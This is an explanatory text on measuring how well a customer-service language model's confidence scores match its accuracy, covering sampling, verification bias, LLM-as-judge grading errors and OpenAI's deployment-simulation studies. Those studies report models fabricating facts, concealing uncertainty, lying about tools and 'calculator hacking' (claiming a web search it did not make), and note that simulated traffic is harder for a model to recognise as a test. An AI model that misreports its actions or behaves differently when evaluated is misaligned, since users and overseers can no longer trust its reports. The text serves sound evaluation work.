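The company first has to define its target population, which might be every draft that the model wrote for a customer in March, in any language. The population should include drafts that the 90% rule passed to human agents, because without them the company couldn't tell whether a threshold of 80% would have been safe. Software then picks drafts at random from the complete log. Drafts from the same conversation tend to share errors, so 500 drafts from 50 long conversations are less informative than 500 drafts from separate conversations.

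The log should contain the confidence score that the model gave at the time, since a later model or a different prompt could produce another score for the same reply. Graders should not see this score. A grader who sees 97% next to a doubtful reply may be more inclined to mark it correct, which would make the scores look better calibrated than they are. Knowing a woman's history seems to have similarly swayed the pathologists in Elie and Coste's smear study. Graders also need to know what was true on the day of the reply, because the company may have since moved a setting.

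### How many replies to grade

To estimate an accuracy $a$ to within a margin $h$, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{h^2}$$

graded replies. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 456. To check only the 90% rule, it can sample only replies above the threshold, and would need about 864 of them if 90% are right.

A full calibration curve, which shows the accuracy at every confidence level, requires many more replies. At 95% accuracy, 456 replies contain only about 23 errors, or two or three for each of ten bins. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, with equally full bins and accuracy close to 95% in each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.026. This is because ECE counts gaps in both directions, so they don't cancel out.

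Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a prediction model on new patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates it with a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. The paper shows 100 calibration curves, each drawn from 100 simulated patients. The curves scatter widely even though the simulation assumes that all the predicted risks are correct.

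When validating a clinical prediction model, the number of patients who have the predicted event matters more than the total number of patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to use more than 250 events and 250 non-events, but finds that simulating the particular model gives more reliable sample sizes than such rules. For the company, wrong replies are the rarer event, so the number of wrong replies in the sample matters more than the total number of replies.

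| Wrong replies needed | Replies to grade at 95% accuracy | Replies to grade at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

The more accurate the model is, the more replies the company has to grade to find out how its confidence relates to its errors.

### Checking only the complaints

Companies are more likely to grade the replies that customers dispute than thousands of ordinary ones. This produces verification bias, the distortion that the smear study avoided by examining every woman. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives prostate cancer screening as a typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites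 a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Suppose the company's model sends 10,000 replies and 1,000 of them draw complaints. Of those 1,000, 40% are wrong, compared with only 3% of the other 9,000, because most customers who get a wrong reply notice it and complain. If the company checks only the replies that drew complaints, it finds an error rate of 40%, while the true rate across all replies is 6.7%.

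The company can estimate the true rate without grading every reply. It grades 200 random replies from the complaints and 300 from the rest, then weights each one by the number of replies it represents.

| | Replies | Graded | Weight | Wrong among those graded | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 80 | 400 |
| No complaint | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 9 | 270 |
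| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 89 | 670 |

The estimated error rate is 6.7% (670 out of 10,000 replies). Without the weights, it would be 17.8% (89 out of 500). A model that gave every reply 93.3% confidence would therefore be calibrated overall, but it would look overconfident by about 33 points on the complaints alone and by 11 points in the unweighted sample.

Statisticians call this a two-phase design. In the first phase, the company records easily collected information about every reply, such as whether it drew a complaint. In the second, it pays for grades on a sample. It can use the same weights to calculate the ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, as it did when reweighting its benchmark. Here it doesn't have to estimate the weights, because it sets them by choosing how many replies to grade from each group. Every group must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for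 leaving a group out entirely.

The margin of error in this example is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of 500. The gain is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the replies without complaints, where nine sampled errors represent 270. Grading more replies with complaints would hardly reduce the margin, even though graders would find the most mistakes there.

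### Checking only the low-confidence replies

The 90% rule also causes verification bias, because human agents check low-confidence drafts closely and never see the rest. The earlier threshold flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Suppose we apply it to 10,000 drafts with 95% accuracy, and agents check every flagged draft and a random tenth of the accepted ones.

| | Wrong, all drafts | Right, all drafts | Wrong, checked drafts | Right, checked drafts |
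|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 950 | 350 | 950 |
| Accepted | 150 | 8,550 | 15 | 855 |

Among the checked drafts, the threshold seems to have a sensitivity of 96% (350 of 365 errors caught) instead of 70%, and a specificity of 47% (855 of 1,805) instead of 90%. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine when only patients with a positive result get the definitive test.

Begg and Greenes proposed a standard correction, which here means counting each checked draft from the accepted group ten times. It assumes that the chance of a check depends on the test result and not on whether the answer is wrong. Checking a random tenth of accepted drafts satisfies this assumption, but checking accepted replies because of a complaint does not. The correction is also unstable when the checks find few missed errors. If agents checked only 87 accepted drafts, each error they found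 would count 100 times. They would have a 22% chance of finding no errors, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%. Finding three would give an estimate of 54%.

A company could also use different standards for the two groups without noticing. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of blood clots in the lung in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had angiography, the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, researchers relied on seeing no signs of a clot during follow-up. The company would do something similar if agents looked up the right answer for every flagged draft but treated a customer's silence as proof that an automatic reply was right. In the example with complaints, 270 wrong replies would count as right.

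### Errors in automated grading

A language model can grade every reply at little cost, but its mistakes affect the measured calibration. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the grader accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $a$, the grader will mark a share

$$p = q_1 a + (1-q_0)(1-a)$$

of the answers as right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%.

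If this grader scores a perfectly calibrated model's replies, those with 95% confidence will appear 87% accurate and those with 50% confidence will appear 60% accurate. The grader's errors alone will make the model look overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low.

Solving the equation for $a$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which has the same form as the formula for label shift:

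$$a = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

People grade some of the same replies, and the company uses their grades to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$. The correction can be badly wrong when there are too few human grades. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used this correction to study how often language models recommend titles that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue of films, people had labelled only three missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

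Lee and colleagues also show a case in which about 200 human grades are enough for a confidence interval shorter than 10 points. But in that case the corrected accuracy is zero. At 95% accuracy, the same grader would be of little use with this correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares it with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human grades and uses the automated ones to adjust them:

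$$\hat{a} = \bar{y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{human}})$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{human}}$ is the accuracy according to people, $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all replies that the automated grader accepts, and $\hat{p}_{\text{human}}$ is the share it accepts among the replies that people graded. The weight $\lambda$ is small if the grader is poor, and if it is zero, the grader has no effect on the result.

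The next table shows how many randomly chosen replies people would have to grade to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within two points. It assumes the automated grader has marked enough replies that they add no uncertainty.

| Automated grader | People only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones | 456 | 2,560 | 387 |
| Accepts 99% of right answers, rejects 90% of wrong ones | 456 | 169 | 123 |

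With the weaker grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction would require over five times as many human grades as using human grades alone. The company should therefore measure its grader's error rates before deciding how much human grading it can save.

Those error rates can change when the model being graded changes. Fiedler summarises a grader by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers, $J$ was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, reusing one model's human grades for both models made the more accurate model look clearly worse. If the vendor updates the company's model, people need to grade some of the new replies. The grader's prompt also has to stay fixed, because *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the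 same grading model can grade the same answers differently when the prompt changes.

If the company applies these corrections to a whole calibration curve at once, it also assumes that grading error rates are the same at every confidence level. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that grading errors unrelated to confidence add noise to AUROC, but errors related to it systematically favour some confidence scores over others. Answer length is one cause, because it affects both some confidence scores and the mistakes some grading methods make. Of the graders in that study, language models were the least affected and agreed most with people.

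An automated grader that usually agrees with people can still distort a comparison of confidence scores. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) tested seven graders on seven confidence scores and found that grading errors helped some scores and harmed others, in ways that overall agreement with people did not fully explain. It also reports that researchers rarely check their graders. The company should spread its human grades across confidence levels and calculate the automated grader's error rates at each level. The human graders should see neither the confidence score nor the automated verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which can make people more likely to agree with it.

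### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Grading live replies reveals a problem only after customers have received them, and the company would like to know how a new model will behave with its customers before switching to it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for this called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write a reply in place of the old model's. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release, which the researchers later check by applying the same graders to real traffic.

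The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The results may therefore not apply to a customer-service system.

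In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and forecasts can achieve a high correlation just by getting that order right.

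Forecasting how failure rates will change between models is harder. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the hard prompts OpenAI uses in its system cards, which had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, because they produced a 0% failure rate for extremism with every model. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. These results support using random questions rather than difficult ones to predict behaviour in real use, though the number of cases is small.

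A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well as the simulation on average across the 20 categories (p = 0.66 for an advantage of the simulation). The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. These are the categories a developer most needs to know about, but the developer can't tell in advance which they are.

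The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that the model and the questions matched real use. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

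The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat their advantage over the hard prompts as confirmed (p = 0.047).

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional evaluations as tests.

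### The same method with public conversations

A company without its own traffic could replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations that WildChat users had agreed to release. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies, and the researchers compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in ChatGPT traffic.

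The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Such predictions can separate common problems from rare ones but are far too imprecise to set a threshold. In Williams and colleagues' tests on three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

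The method did worst on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which use tools and work through many steps. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The six include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the two closest to overconfidence, so public conversations are a doubtful basis for measuring calibration.

### From misbehaviour to confidence

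Both studies measured how often models misbehave, not their confidence scores or calibration. OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a general technique for "any deployment-time model property", which would include calibration. But nobody has published such a test, and the most closely related results are not encouraging.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Simulated GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.2 |
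|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals uncertainty | 339 | 247 | 244 |
| Fabricates facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |

In both categories, the previous model's rate was closer to the truth than the simulation.

To adapt the method, the company would replay a random sample of its customers' messages with the new model, using the same instructions, tools and help pages as in live service. It would get a confidence score for each reply the same way it does in live service. If the live system doesn't collect the score as part of the reply, the company should request it separately, so that the request can't influence the answer.

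Grading would be the hardest part. An automated grader can often detect a false claim to have searched the web by checking the reply against the record of tool use. It can't determine from the text whether a customer is owed a refund, so someone has to look up the facts. Many real questions have no single right answer, and the company would have to report how many of these it left out. But it would need far fewer replies than OpenAI did, because wrong answers are much more common than the misbehaviour OpenAI tracked. About 456 graded replies could estimate the new model's accuracy to within two percentage points, and a few thousand could show its calibration curve.

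The company should also replay its current model on conversations that model has already handled, and compare accuracy and confidence with the live results. Any difference larger than chance comes from the simulation. For example, the simulated model may see a help page that the company has since corrected. After the switch, a graded sample of live replies would show how accurate the forecast was. A replay can't include questions that customers begin to ask only because the new model is better.

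### What to report

Medicine has reporting standards for studies of this kind. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (September 2025, listed by the EQUATOR Network) covers studies that test how accurately an AI system makes a diagnosis. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for models that predict a patient's risk. Both guidelines are relevant to the company because a confidence threshold works like a diagnostic test and a confidence score works like a predicted risk. The following list adapts items from TRIPOD+AI to confidence scores.

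| What to report | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Target population | All drafts for customers in March, in any language |
| Exclusions | Messages with attachments, and questions with no gradable answer, with the number of each |
| System | Model version, instructions, tools and method of producing confidence scores |
| Sampling | Each group's chance of selection, and the weights |
| Grading | Who graded, what they could see, and the automated grader's error rates |
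| Sample size | Number of replies graded, number wrong, and the reason for choosing that size |
| Difficulty distribution | Share of questions at each difficulty level, next to the benchmark's shares |
| Overall results | Accuracy, overconfidence, calibration curve and AUROC, with confidence intervals |
| Results by stratum | The same figures by difficulty, topic and language |
| Recalibration | Any change to the scores or the threshold, and the results afterwards |
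| Next check | A date, and the events that would bring it forward |

The checklist includes a comparison of important characteristics of the original and new patients. Difficulty is not listed, but it is the obvious counterpart to those characteristics. The date of the next check is an addition to the checklist. Collins, Moons and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", which applies even more to a model that its vendor can replace overnight.

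The company should repeat the measurement whenever the model, its instructions or the product changes, and at regular intervals, because traffic changes without announcement. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when a new model replaced it, though updates to the models' instructions caused some of this variation. Small samples will miss small changes, so if the company grades 456 replies each time, it will usually detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% but will usually miss a fall to 93%.
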